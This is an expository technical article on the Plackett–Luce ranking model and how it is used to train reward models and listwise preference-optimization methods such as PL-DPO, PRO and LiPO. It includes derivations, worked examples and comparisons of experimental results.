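# The Plackett–Luce ranking model in reward learning and listwise preference optimization

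## The ranking model and the choice assumption behind it

The Plackett–Luce model is a formula for the probability that a set of items comes out in a particular order, from best to worst. Statisticians and psychologists developed it for data such as votes, races and consumer surveys. Developers of language models now use it more narrowly, to turn an annotator's ranking of several responses to the same prompt into a training loss. This loss is a number that falls as the scores from the model being trained come to agree with the annotator's ranking.

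Much of this work belongs to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model, a network that gives each response to a prompt a single score, so that the scores agree with annotators' preferences. They then train the policy, which is the language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, to write responses that score well. Developers usually train the reward model by maximum likelihood, which means looking for the parameters that make the recorded preferences most probable. The loss is the negative logarithm of the preferences' probability, so developers have to assume a formula for that probability.

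For pairs the standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model. Each response i has a positive weight wᵢ, and

P(i beats j) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

In reward learning, the weight is the exponential of the reward, wᵢ = exp(rᵢ), so the probability that response i beats response j depends only on the difference rᵢ − rⱼ. A response whose reward is one point higher wins about 73% of the time. Bradley and Terry published the model in 1952, though Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, traces it to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo.

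A ranking of K responses implies K(K−1)/2 pairs, and a developer can fit Bradley–Terry to all of them (the full pairwise split). Modelling the ranking as a single event requires a further assumption about how people choose among more than two options.

### Luce's choice axiom

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that assumption in 1959. Let S be a set of options, T a smaller set inside it, and i an option in T. In the form that Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, give it, the axiom is

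P(i from S) = P(i from T) × P(anything in T, from S)

Choosing i from the large set works as if the person first chose the group T and then chose i as though the items in T were the only options.

Weights follow almost at once. Take S to be everything on offer, suppose every option has some chance of being the choice, and define wᵢ as P(i from S). Rearranging the axiom gives

P(i from T) = wᵢ / (sum of the weights in T)

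for every T. One positive number per option therefore fixes the choice probabilities for every possible menu. Multiplying all the weights by the same constant leaves the probabilities alone, and Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, restates Luce's result that this is the only freedom left in them. Economists know the same rule as the multinomial logit model, and machine-learning researchers as the softmax function.

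The odds of choosing option i over option j are wᵢ to wⱼ, whatever else is in the set. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). It differs from Kenneth Arrow's condition of the same name, which is not about probabilities. Guiver and Snelson (2009), in *Bayesian inference for Plackett-Luce ranking models*, illustrate IIA with four items. The ratio between the chances of choosing the first and the third must be the same when all four are available as when only those two are.

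Alós-Ferrer and Mihm point out that the axiom places no constraint on choices from pairs alone, because a pair contains no smaller set that offers a choice. For pairs, Bradley–Terry requires a separate condition, Luce's product rule, which says that across three separate comparisons, the probability that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A must equal the probability of the reverse cycle. Fitting Bradley–Terry to pairs collected one at a time therefore relies on the product rule, while fitting choices from larger sets relies on the full axiom, a stronger claim about people that experiments can contradict.

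### Plackett's distribution over rankings

Luce's axiom covers a single choice. Plackett (1975), in *The Analysis of Permutations*, wanted a probability distribution over all r! orders of r objects, and applied it to voting data; Guiver and Snelson describe his aim as modelling the result of a horse race. The formula treats a ranking as a run of choices. The annotator picks the best item from the full set, then the best of what remains, and so on, each time with probability proportional to weight:

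P(i₁, i₂, …, i_K) = w(i₁)/[w(i₁) + … + w(i_K)] × w(i₂)/[w(i₂) + … + w(i_K)] × … × 1

The last factor is 1 because only one item is left. With two items, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. Hunter notes that Pendergrass and Bradley had already proposed the three-item case in 1960.

Suppose an annotator ranks responses A, B and C, which have weights 4, 2 and 1. The probability that A comes first is 4/7. Once A is placed, B ranks above C with probability 2/3. So P(A, B, C) = 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21. The probabilities of all six possible rankings are as follows.

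| Ranking | Successive choices | Probability | In 105ths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4/7 × 2/3 | 8/21 | 40 |
| A, C, B | 4/7 × 1/3 | 4/21 | 20 |
| B, A, C | 2/7 × 4/5 | 8/35 | 24 |
| B, C, A | 2/7 × 1/5 | 2/35 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 1/7 × 4/6 | 2/21 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 1/7 × 2/6 | 1/21 | 5 |

The last column adds up to 105, so the probabilities sum to 1. A ranks above B in the first, second and fifth rows, which account for 40 + 20 + 10 = 70 of the 105 parts, or 2/3. Bradley–Terry gives the same probability, 4/(4 + 2), from A and B alone.

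Hunter proves that the probability of a given order among any subset of the items is the same whether one computes it from those items alone or adds up the probabilities of all the longer rankings that contain it. One likelihood can therefore combine rankings of different lengths, such as four responses to one prompt and nine to another. It can also include a ranking that stops early. If an annotator names only the top three responses, Guiver and Snelson drop the factors for the later places.

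The formula also has very few parameters, which is itself an assumption. Dansie (1988), in *The Analysis of Permutations*, a doctoral thesis that shares Plackett's title, sets out Plackett's full proposal as a hierarchy of models, the first stage of which is now called Plackett–Luce. For four items, the first stage has 3 free parameters, the second has 11, and the last has 23, enough to fit any distribution over the 24 orders. The second stage lets the chance that an item comes next depend on the item just before it, whereas the first stage does not and gives each item the same weight from the first choice to the last. The basic model also rules out judges who are more accurate about the top places than the bottom ones, though Guiver and Snelson mention extensions that allow for them.

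The direction of the choices matters too. If the annotator works from the bottom, throwing out the worst response first with probability proportional to one over its weight, every pairwise probability stays the same: A still beats B 2/3 of the time and C 4/5 of the time. But C now finishes last with probability 4/7, about 0.57, where the table gives 64/105, about 0.61. Two ranking models can therefore have the same pairwise probabilities but different probabilities for whole rankings. Fitting whole rankings requires an assumption that the pairwise probabilities don't determine, and this assumption can help or hurt depending on how annotators actually work.

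### The same model as noisy utilities

A second model gives the same probabilities without assuming successive choices. Each response has a utility equal to its reward plus random noise, and the annotator sorts the responses by utility. L. L. Thurstone proposed a model of this kind in 1927, with normally distributed noise. The sorted order follows Plackett–Luce exactly if the noise is independent across responses and follows the Gumbel (double exponential) distribution, for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)). Yellott credits the result for single choices to Holman and Marley.

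The proof uses the fact that a Gumbel variable is minus the logarithm of an exponential waiting time E with rate 1. The utility of response i is then log wᵢ − log Eᵢ, so the response with the highest utility is the one with the smallest Eᵢ/wᵢ, which is itself an exponential waiting time with rate wᵢ. If three alarm clocks ring at random with rates 4, 2 and 1, the first clock rings first with probability 4/7. Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so the time already elapsed doesn't affect the other two clocks, and the second rings before the third with probability 2/3. The probability of this order is the product, which is again 8/21.

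The Gumbel distribution above has a standard deviation of about 1.28. A's reward exceeds B's by only ln 2, about 0.69, so the noise puts B ahead of A in a third of rankings.

For pairs, Bradley–Terry requires only that the difference between two noise terms follow the logistic distribution. Yellott shows that some noise distributions other than the Gumbel, though rather unnatural, also meet this condition. Once the data include choices from three options, only the Gumbel gives Luce's choice probabilities. Yellott also derives the Gumbel from a weaker requirement than Luce's axiom, which is that replacing every option with k identical copies should not change the total probability of choosing each kind. For example, the chance of choosing coffee should be the same whether someone is offered one cup each of coffee, tea and milk or k cups of each. Among models with independent, identically distributed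 noise, only the Gumbel has this property for every k. The requirement is hard to dispute when every option is copied equally, but the best-known objections to IIA start from cases where only one option is copied.

### What rankings leave undetermined

Adding a constant c to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the probability of any ranking, because it multiplies every weight by exp(c), and this factor cancels from each fraction in the likelihood. For example, rewards of 1.39, 0.69 and 0 for A, B and C give the same ranking probabilities as rewards of 11.39, 10.69 and 10.

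Annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so rankings determine rewards up to a constant that can differ from prompt to prompt. They do not determine whether a good answer to an easy question should score higher than a fair answer to a hard one. Any such difference in a trained reward model comes from the network and its training rather than from the preference data. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preferences without a separate reward model, also uses the freedom to choose this constant for each prompt.

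### Fitting the weights

When the items form a fixed list and each appears in many rankings, the classic method is Hunter's minorization–maximization (MM) algorithm. The log-likelihood has a term −ln(sum of the remaining weights) for each choice, and these terms tie the weights together. Hunter replaces each one with a straight line that touches it at the current weights and lies below it everywhere else. The weights then separate, and each has its own one-variable problem with an exact solution:

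new wₜ = nₜ / Σ [1 / (total current weight of the items still unplaced)]

Here nₜ is the number of rankings in which item t ranks above last place. The sum runs over every choice, in every ranking, for which t was still available, except the final place, where only one item remains. The replacement never exceeds the log-likelihood and equals it at the current weights, so no step can lower the likelihood.

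With 105 rankings that match the table exactly, the algorithm starts from equal weights of 1. A finishes last in 11 rankings, so its count is 94. It is available at all 105 first choices, where the total weight is 3, and at the second choice in the 45 rankings it does not lead, where the total is 2. Its new weight is 94 / (105/3 + 45/2) = 94/57.5, or about 1.63. The same calculation gives about 1.03 for B and 0.51 for C. Rescaled so that C has weight 1, the weights after one step are 3.19, 2.02 and 1, close to the true 4, 2 and 1. At the true weights, the update for A gives 94/23.5 = 4, so the algorithm makes no further change.

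The weights have a finite maximum-likelihood estimate only if, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, some member of each group ranks above some member of the other at least once. If one group always wins, raising all its weights together always improves the likelihood, so there is no maximum. Hunter had this problem with data from the 2002 NASCAR season, which had 36 races and 87 drivers. Four drivers finished last in every race they entered, and he had to remove them before fitting the other 83. MM then converged in 26 iterations, with about one sixty-fifth of the arithmetic that a modified Newton–Raphson method needed.

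Maximum likelihood can give poor estimates even when the condition is met. Guiver and Snelson reanalyzed the same 83 drivers and found that maximum likelihood gave the top two ranks to men who had each raced once. Their Bayesian method, which puts a prior on the weights, moved both to the middle of the ranking.

Preference data for language models are sparser still. Each prompt has its own responses, and often a single annotator ranks them once. The top response has then never lost and the bottom one has never won, so weights fitted separately for that prompt would grow without bound. A reward model instead computes every reward from the text with one shared set of network parameters, so rankings on one prompt help determine scores on another, and the model can score responses that nobody has ranked. However, MM can no longer split the fit into one-variable problems, because changing any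 parameter changes many rewards at once.

Gradient descent needs only the slope of the loss, which the network can pass back to its parameters. *Accelerated MM Algorithms for Ranking Scores Inference from Comparison Data* (2019) shows that even for fixed lists of items, MM converges at essentially the same rate as gradient descent. In gradient descent, the reward of the item the annotator picks at each choice gets an upward push of one minus its predicted probability, and the reward of every other available item gets a downward push equal to that item's predicted probability. If the annotator returns the ranking A, B, C and the current weights are 4, 2 and 1, the total pushes are +9/21 for A, +1/21 for B and −10/21 for C. B hardly moves because its downward push from the first choice nearly offsets its upward push from the second. The pushes sum to zero because adding a constant to every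 reward leaves the loss unchanged.

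## Statistical theory: training a reward model on whole rankings or on pairs

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, set the pattern for training reward models on rankings. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had labelers rank four to nine responses to a prompt. Their reward-model dataset held about 33,000 training prompts. They split each ranking into all its pairs and averaged the Bradley–Terry loss over each prompt's pairs, rather than modeling the ranking as a single event.

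They also kept all the pairs from a prompt together in one batch element. When they shuffled the pairs into one large dataset instead, the reward model overfitted. With K responses to a prompt, each response belongs to K−1 pairs, so a single pass over the shuffled pairs trains on each response eight times when K is nine.

The alternative is the Plackett–Luce loss, which the developers of the Starling reward models used. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes both approaches.

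For the ranking A, B, C with weights 4, 2 and 1, the Plackett–Luce loss is −ln(8/21), about 0.97. Splitting the ranking into its three pairs and adding their losses gives −ln(2/3 × 4/5 × 2/3) = −ln(16/45), about 1.03. The pairwise loss is higher because it treats the three comparisons as independent, which assigns probability 8/45 to cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A, or the reverse) that no ranking can contain.

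### Which pairs recover the right rewards

The false assumption that pairs are independent does not bias the rewards. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove this in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. With unlimited data, the expected loss on each pair is a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted win probabilities. This divergence is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, so the true rewards minimize the loss on every pair. Correlations between pairs do not change the expected total loss, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. The proof also covers nonlinear reward models.

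When training on pairs taken from rankings, the developer must choose which pairs to keep without regard to where the responses finished. The table uses the six ranking probabilities for A, B and C to show the odds a developer would see in the retained pairs if the choice did depend on where they finished.

| Pairs kept from each ranking | A over B | A over C | B over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
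| Best against each of the others | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Best against worst | 3.33 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| Adjacent places only | 1.72 to 1 | 2.75 to 1 | 1.84 to 1 |

For A and C, the best-versus-worst rule keeps only the rankings A, B, C (probability 40/105) and C, B, A (5/105), so the odds of A over C among the kept rankings are 8 to 1. Using only adjacent pairs errs in the opposite direction, because responses that differ greatly in quality tend to have others ranked between them.

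The second row is correct because independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) makes it valid to compare each pick with everything still available. The full split makes these comparisons at every place in the ranking. A developer can drop whole places without causing bias, but dropping some of the losers according to where they later finish does cause it.

Statisticians call the conversion of rankings into pairs "rank breaking." *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* (Azari Soufiani et al., 2013) identified classes of breaking that recover Plackett–Luce weights and classes that do not. When rankings are partial, splitting them naively into pairs can produce estimates that converge to the wrong weights. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) addresses this by weighting the pairs unequally, depending on the structure of the data.

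Some researchers still train on selected pairs. In *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had music experts rank four candidate recordings for each set of lyrics and instructions, then kept only the pair with the largest preference gap from each ranking. This gave about 2,000 pairs, whereas using all six pairs from each ranking would have given about 12,000. They trained the music generator on the selected pairs with DPO, whose standard loss has the same Bradley–Terry form. If the gap is measured as a difference in rank, each pair consists of the best and worst candidates.

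An advantage of this rule is that fewer labels put the worse response first. In the three-response example, the retained labels put A above C in 8 cases out of 9, compared with 4 out of 5 for all pairs. But the fitted rewards exaggerate differences in quality. The gap between A and C becomes ln 8 (about 2.08) instead of ln 4 (about 1.39). Dividing all the rewards by a constant would not correct this, because the rule stretches the gap between A and B by 74% and the gap between B and C by only 26%. The order of the three responses stays the same, so the exaggeration doesn't matter here to a developer who only wants to pick the best one. The sizes of the gaps matter more in RLHF, where policy training usually balances reward against staying close to the reference policy.

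### How much precision the full likelihood adds

Both the full split and the full likelihood approach the true rewards if Plackett–Luce is correct. To study how fast, Zhu and colleagues use a simplified reward model, r = θ·φ, where φ is a fixed list of d features of the prompt and response, and θ is the list of coefficients to learn. In a language model, φ would be the output of the network with its last layer removed, so the theory covers training the last layer only.

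They measure error by the root-mean-square mistake in predicted reward differences, taken over the pairs in the data. With n rankings, and leaving out a small regularization term, their bounds hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

full split: error ≤ C √[(d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n)]

full likelihood: error ≤ C √[K⁴(d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n)]

Here C is a constant, and γ shrinks exponentially as the range of possible rewards grows, though its exact form differs between the two bounds. The factor K⁴ inside the square root multiplies the second bound by K², which is 16 for four responses and 81 for nine. Both bounds are upper limits on the error, so this difference doesn't establish that training on pairs is better. Zhu and colleagues think the K⁴ probably reflects a loose proof. They treat K as a small constant anyway, arguing that people struggle to compare more than a handful of items.

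Their large-sample result instead favors the full likelihood. As n grows, both estimates become normally distributed around the true θ, and the full-likelihood estimate has the lower variance. This follows from the classical result that, when the model is correct, no other estimator of this general kind has a lower asymptotic variance than maximum likelihood. The split estimator has higher variance because it treats correlated comparisons as independent.

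To check this, Zhu and colleagues drew features and coefficients from a three-dimensional Gaussian distribution, generated rankings of four and of nine responses, and fitted both estimators to between 10 and 500 samples. The full-likelihood estimator had the smaller error, and the difference was larger with nine responses than with four.

When all the responses have equal reward, the variance in common units is (4/3)(K+1)/K for the split and (K−1)/(K−H) for the full likelihood, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. The split's variance is therefore about 6% higher with four responses and 14% higher with nine, and never more than one third higher, however long the ranking. In these two cases, switching from the split to the full likelihood helps about as much as collecting 6% or 14% more rankings. The excess is of the same general size in the running example, where the rewards are unequal. With weights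 4, 2 and 1, it ranges from 1% for the difference between A and B to 8% for the difference between B and C.

By the same calculation, a ranking of K responses carries as much information as 2(K − H) independent pairs. A ranking of four responses implies 6 pairs but carries the information of about 3.8 independent ones. A ranking of nine implies 36 pairs but carries the information of about 12.3 independent ones. InstructGPT's averaging gives both rankings the same total weight in the loss, although the longer one carries about three times as much information.

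The information in a ranking grows roughly in proportion to the number of responses ranked, not the number of pairs. Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014) prove the corresponding result for a fixed list of items in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*. No method can guarantee an average squared error per item below roughly the number of items divided by the total length of all the rankings. Maximum likelihood under Plackett–Luce comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit if annotators rank randomly assigned items. Random assignment helps because it connects all the items through comparisons.

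### Poor coverage defeats both losses

Accurate rewards on the compared pairs do not guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with one prompt and four responses in which the policy that picks the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward at any sample size.

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
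| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

The true coefficients are (−1, 0.1, 0.9), so a₄ is best. Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between a₁ and a₂, which differ only in the second feature. Only the remaining comparison, between a₂ and a₃, gives information about the first feature's coefficient. The worse response, a₂, wins it about 27% of the time, and maximum likelihood then usually makes that coefficient positive. The policy then picks a₁ or a₂ and loses at least 1 point. The proof allows for an even chance that the second coefficient is estimated well enough for this to happen, so the expected loss is at least 0.26 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.13. Increasing n does not help, because there is still only one comparison between a₂ and a₃.

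Pessimism fixes the policy without new data. The developer takes every coefficient vector that is reasonably consistent with the comparisons and judges each policy by its worst reward over that set. In effect, this lowers each response's score in proportion to the uncertainty about its features. Here the penalty is heavy for a₁ and a₂, which rely on the first feature, and light for a₄, because n − 1 comparisons provide information about the second. The loss then shrinks at a rate of 1/√n. In simulations with 10 to 500 samples, each repeated 100 times, the pessimistic policy improved steadily while the ordinary one did not.

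Pessimism can only work if the data cover the features of the best response. Replacing pairs with rankings would help only where the extra responses fill gaps in coverage, and the choice between the two losses does not affect coverage. Zhu and colleagues also note that their algorithm may not carry over directly to neural networks. They see the usual RLHF penalty for moving away from the original policy as a practical substitute.

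### Longer rankings, and choosing what to rank

In the bounds above, longer rankings do not improve the rate at which error falls. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) prove in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* that they can when the learner chooses which responses the annotator ranks. In each of T rounds, a prompt arrives at random, the learner selects up to K responses, and the annotator ranks them according to Plackett–Luce. Their algorithm, M-AUPO, starts from the most informative pair and adds responses one at a time as long as the average uncertainty within the set does not fall.

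If every round uses K responses, the final policy falls short of the best one by at most about d/√(TK), up to logarithmic factors and a second term that shrinks faster. Going from two responses to eight halves the leading term. Lee and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better than about d/(K√T), so the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of √K. The information count 2(K − H) grows in proportion to K, which is consistent with the upper bound.

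The leading term of the bound is the same whether M-AUPO uses the Plackett–Luce loss or splits each ranking into all its pairs. The theorem therefore supports collecting longer rankings but gives no reason to prefer either loss. The lower-order term favors pairs, since the Plackett–Luce version has an extra factor of K⁴, but the theorem for pairs also assumes that K is small relative to d.

In Lee and colleagues' synthetic test, with 100 possible responses, five features and sets of five, the shortfall after 200 rounds was about 0.04 with the Plackett–Luce loss and 0.02 when rankings were split into pairs. This need not conflict with Zhu and colleagues' result, because the two experiments measure different things. With the Plackett–Luce loss, M-AUPO chooses each set using an average over all the rankings the annotator might return, which the implementation approximates. The pairwise version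 computes its selection criterion exactly. Lee and colleagues attribute the pairwise version's better result to this difference, which would not arise for a developer with a fixed set of rankings.

They then tested the pairwise version on two real question-and-answer datasets, including Nectar, which has seven answers per question. Performance improved as K rose from 2 to 7. However, an existing reward model supplied the rankings, so the test did not include the errors and fatigue of people ranking seven long answers.

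### If annotators do not follow Plackett–Luce

The full split is correct whenever the pairwise win rates within rankings follow Bradley–Terry, which is a weaker condition than the full likelihood needs. The annotator who ranks from the bottom up satisfies this condition but violates Plackett–Luce. If A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1, unlimited rankings from such an annotator give odds for A over C of exactly 4 to 1 under the full split and about 3.7 to 1 under the Plackett–Luce likelihood.

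This error is small, but more data will not remove it, whereas the full likelihood's advantage in variance matters less as data accumulate. The full likelihood should therefore do better when there are few rankings and annotators actually choose from the top, while the split is safer when there are many rankings and doubts about how people produce them. The split can still go wrong, because a mixed population of annotators with different tastes may not follow Bradley–Terry either.

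The variance ranking and the guarantee for longer rankings both assume Plackett–Luce, but the case of the four responses does not, because it uses only pairs. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) relaxes this assumption to a wider family of noisy-utility models, but its algorithms are designed to recover the order of the items, not their rewards.

### A comparison with machine-made rankings

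Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, compared the two losses by training a simulated robot arm on three tasks. Instead of generating rankings from a formula, they had a vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rank sets of three, four or five images of the arm's attempts by progress. A neural network learned a reward from these rankings, and the arm learned to maximize it. Training with either loss used four ranking requests in each of 182 rounds, with images drawn at random. The table shows the average success rate over five runs.

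| Task | Images ranked | Plackett–Luce | Full split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 3 | 74% | 83% |
| | 4 | 86% | 84% |
| | 5 | 81% | 89% |
| Close a door | 3 | 40% | 44% |
| | 4 | 48% | 52% |
| | 5 | 54% | 47% |
| Press a button | 3 | 22% | 36% |
| | 4 | 41% | 45% |
| | 5 | 26% | 7% |

The split has the higher average in six of the nine rows. The largest difference favors Plackett–Luce, with 26% success against 7% on the button task with five images, and Katkuri and colleagues read it as a sign that keeping the whole ranking can help. Its p-value was 0.045 before correction for nine comparisons and 0.405 after, so it is weak evidence. Success rates also varied widely between runs. On the door task with five images, the split's five runs ended at 10%, 25%, 100%, 100% and 0%. Five runs are too few to detect an advantage of the size that the variance formulas predict.

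The experiment also provides little evidence that longer rankings are better in themselves. With the same number of requests, a reward model trained on single pairs reached 89% on the drawer, 39% on the door and 38% on the button, and the differences from the longer rankings were within the noise. The choice of images may matter more. In a small follow-up on the drawer task, with one three-image Plackett–Luce ranking per round and three runs, success averaged 27% with random images and 93% with images showing different stages of the task.

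## Training experiments: optimizing a language model directly on rankings

DPO trains the policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived the method for pairs and, in an appendix, for whole rankings. The ranking version is called PL-DPO.

### From the ranking likelihood to a loss on the policy

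The derivation starts from the usual RLHF objective, which is to maximize expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference policy. The constant β sets the price of moving away from the reference. For any reward r, the best policy has an exact formula:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is a response, and Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over every possible response. Nobody can compute that sum for a language model, but taking logarithms and rearranging isolates it:

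r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The first term is the implicit reward. The second is the same for every response to the prompt, so it multiplies every Plackett–Luce weight by Z(x) to the power β. Write u for the rest of the weight, which is the ratio π/π_ref raised to the power β. The first choice among A, B and C then has probability

Z^β u_A / (Z^β u_A + Z^β u_B + Z^β u_C) = u_A / (u_A + u_B + u_C)

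The same factor cancels from the choice between B and C, and from every stage of a longer ranking, because adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt never changes a ranking's probability. What remains depends only on the two policies:

PL-DPO loss = −Σₖ log[u(iₖ) / (u(iₖ) + … + u(i_K))]

With two responses, this is the ordinary DPO loss. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the substitution loses no generality. If the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability, any reward function has exactly one equivalent that takes the form of an implicit reward.

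With the default β = 0.1, a response has a weight of 4 when the policy makes it 4¹⁰ (about a million) times as likely as the reference policy does. For a 200-token response, that is an average increase in probability of about 7% per token.

PL-DPO's gradient on the log-probabilities is β times the gradient a reward model would receive. For the ranking A, B, C with weights 4, 2 and 1, it pushes the log-probabilities of A, B and C by β times +3/7, +1/21 and −10/21. Splitting the ranking into all its pairs gives β times +8/15, 0 and −8/15, which is nearly the same direction.

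The two losses differ more on longer lists. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so every implicit reward is zero. With eight responses, PL-DPO pushes the best one up by 0.88β and the worst one down by 1.72β, because the best is a candidate in only the first of the seven choices, while the worst is a candidate in all seven and loses each time. The full split pushes them equally hard in opposite directions.

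Rafailov and colleagues did not run any experiments with PL-DPO. In one experiment, they had four completions for each of 25,000 film review openings and formed six pairs from each set of four.

### The same losses in web search

The PL-DPO loss already existed in learning to rank, the field that trains search engines to order documents for a query. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) makes the connection by treating the prompt as the query, the responses as the documents and the implicit reward as the document's score. With this mapping, PL-DPO is ListMLE (Xia and colleagues, 2008), the negative log-likelihood of a ranking under Plackett–Luce.

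ListNet, which Cao and colleagues proposed a year earlier, compares only the probabilities of coming first. It needs a numerical label ψ for each response as well as the order. The form that Liu and colleagues use, with s for the score, is

ListNet loss = −Σₖ (ψₖ / Σⱼψⱼ) × log[exp(sₖ) / Σⱼexp(sⱼ)]

Labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 become target probabilities of 66%, 33% and just under 1%. ListNet therefore uses the sizes of the gaps between the responses' labels, which ListMLE discards, but its loss has no term for the choice of second place.

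### Preference Ranking Optimization

Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, were early to train a language model with a loss of this kind. They extended the pairwise loss to "best against all the rest," repeated it down the list, and noticed the resemblance to Plackett–Luce afterwards. Their method, PRO, departs from PL-DPO in three ways:

- The score of a response is its average log-probability per token, with no reference policy.
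- A supervised loss also trains the policy to imitate the top response. Its coefficient is 0.05(K − 1)², so it grows quickly with the length of the ranking.
- At each choice, a temperature rescales the score of every lower response according to how far a reward model places it below the chosen one. A larger gap is meant to bring a heavier penalty.

With the temperatures, a response's weight depends on which responses it is up against, so the complete loss is no longer a Plackett–Luce likelihood.

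Song and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on Anthropic's dialogue data, which has two responses per prompt. They then added a third response from either Alpaca or ChatGPT and re-sorted each list with a reward model. A different reward model scored the trained policies, giving the following averages out of 100.

| Training data | Imitating the top response only | DPO | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two original responses | 48.83 | 52.75 | 55.35 |
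| Plus one from Alpaca | 57.66 | 59.27 | 58.72 |
| Plus one from ChatGPT | 63.83 | 64.10 | 67.97 |

Song and colleagues write that PRO "consistently acquires more reward than all fine-tuned baselines," but DPO is ahead by 0.55 in the second row.

The first row uses rankings of only two responses, which are pairs, so it cannot show whether training on whole rankings helps. PRO's 2.6-point lead in that row must come from its other ingredients. When Song and colleagues removed both the supervised loss and the temperatures from PRO, its score on the same data fell to 46.17, well below DPO's.

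The third row is the best case for PRO, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking loss either, because Song and colleagues don't explain which pairs they gave DPO from the lists of three. They also tested PRO with only the first choice, the best response against the other two. The score fell only slightly, from 67.97 to 67.75, and from 58.72 to 58.11 with the Alpaca response. The order below first place therefore contributed little, although a list of three has only one choice after the first.

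They also report that rankings of up to five responses generally gave better results. However, each extra response added text from another model, which can improve results by itself. In the table's first column, imitating the top response gained 15 points once ChatGPT's answers were in the pool.

### LiPO: the same data and scores, with different losses

Liu and colleagues ran a much better controlled comparison, in which every loss used the same responses and the same implicit rewards, with β = 0.05. They sampled eight responses per prompt from a fine-tuned T5-large model with 770 million parameters. An 11-billion-parameter reward model compared every pair, and each response's label was its average probability of winning. DPO trained on all the pairs from each list.

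They also introduced a loss of their own, LiPO-λ, which is all-pairs DPO with unequal weights:

LiPO-λ loss = Σ Δᵢⱼ × log(1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))), over pairs with ψᵢ > ψⱼ

Δᵢⱼ = |Gᵢ − Gⱼ| × |1/D(τᵢ) − 1/D(τⱼ)|, where Gᵢ = 2^ψᵢ − 1 and D(τᵢ) = log(1 + τᵢ)

Here τᵢ is response i's position when the list is sorted by the policy's current scores. The weight is how much discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a standard measure of search quality, would change if the two responses swapped positions. The first factor reflects the difference in quality. For the best and worst of three responses, it is about 50 times larger with labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 than with labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. PL-DPO and unweighted DPO treat those two lists the same. The second factor gives more weight to swaps near the top of the list. It is about 21 times as large for positions 1 and 2 as for positions 7 and 8.

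Google's PaLM 2 compared each policy's output with the target text in the dataset. The table shows how often the policy won, with 95% confidence intervals of about ±1 percentage point.

| Loss | Reddit TL;DR (summaries) | AnthropicHH (dialogue) |
|---|---|---|
| ListNet | 58.60% | 28.87% |
| All-pairs DPO | 67.09% | 44.80% |
| PL-DPO | 67.13% | 43.25% |
| LiPO-λ | 68.26% | 47.90% |

PL-DPO tied with all-pairs DPO on summaries and was slightly behind on dialogue, though the intervals overlapped. LiPO-λ was clearly ahead only on dialogue. With an 11-billion-parameter policy, PL-DPO and all-pairs DPO were again within half a point of each other on both tasks, and LiPO-λ led all-pairs DPO by 1.4 points on summaries and 1.0 on dialogue.

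Human raters saw one output from each of these three policies and picked the best. On summaries they chose LiPO-λ 40% of the time, all-pairs DPO 19% and PL-DPO 16%. On dialogue the figures were 27%, 20% and 20%, with ties making up the rest.

ListNet did poorly because its loss is a bad match for this data. Liu and colleagues note that the loss suits sparse labels such as clicks, whereas eight samples from one model are all plausible. The labels here are average win probabilities, which add up to about 4 over the eight responses. Each response's target is its share of that total, so even a perfect response has a target of at most about 23%, and the loss doesn't reward the policy for favoring it more strongly than that.

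They argue that PL-DPO does not improve on pairwise training because it enforces a complete order regardless of how far apart the responses are. This explains why LiPO-λ does better than PL-DPO, but all-pairs DPO also ignores the distances and does no worse than PL-DPO. They also suggest that the pairwise form is less prone to bad behavior on lists, but they do not test this. A simpler reason to expect a tie is that Zhu and colleagues proved the full likelihood's advantage for rankings drawn at random from Plackett–Luce, whereas here a reward model sorted the responses. It would return the same order every time, so there was no such noise to average out.

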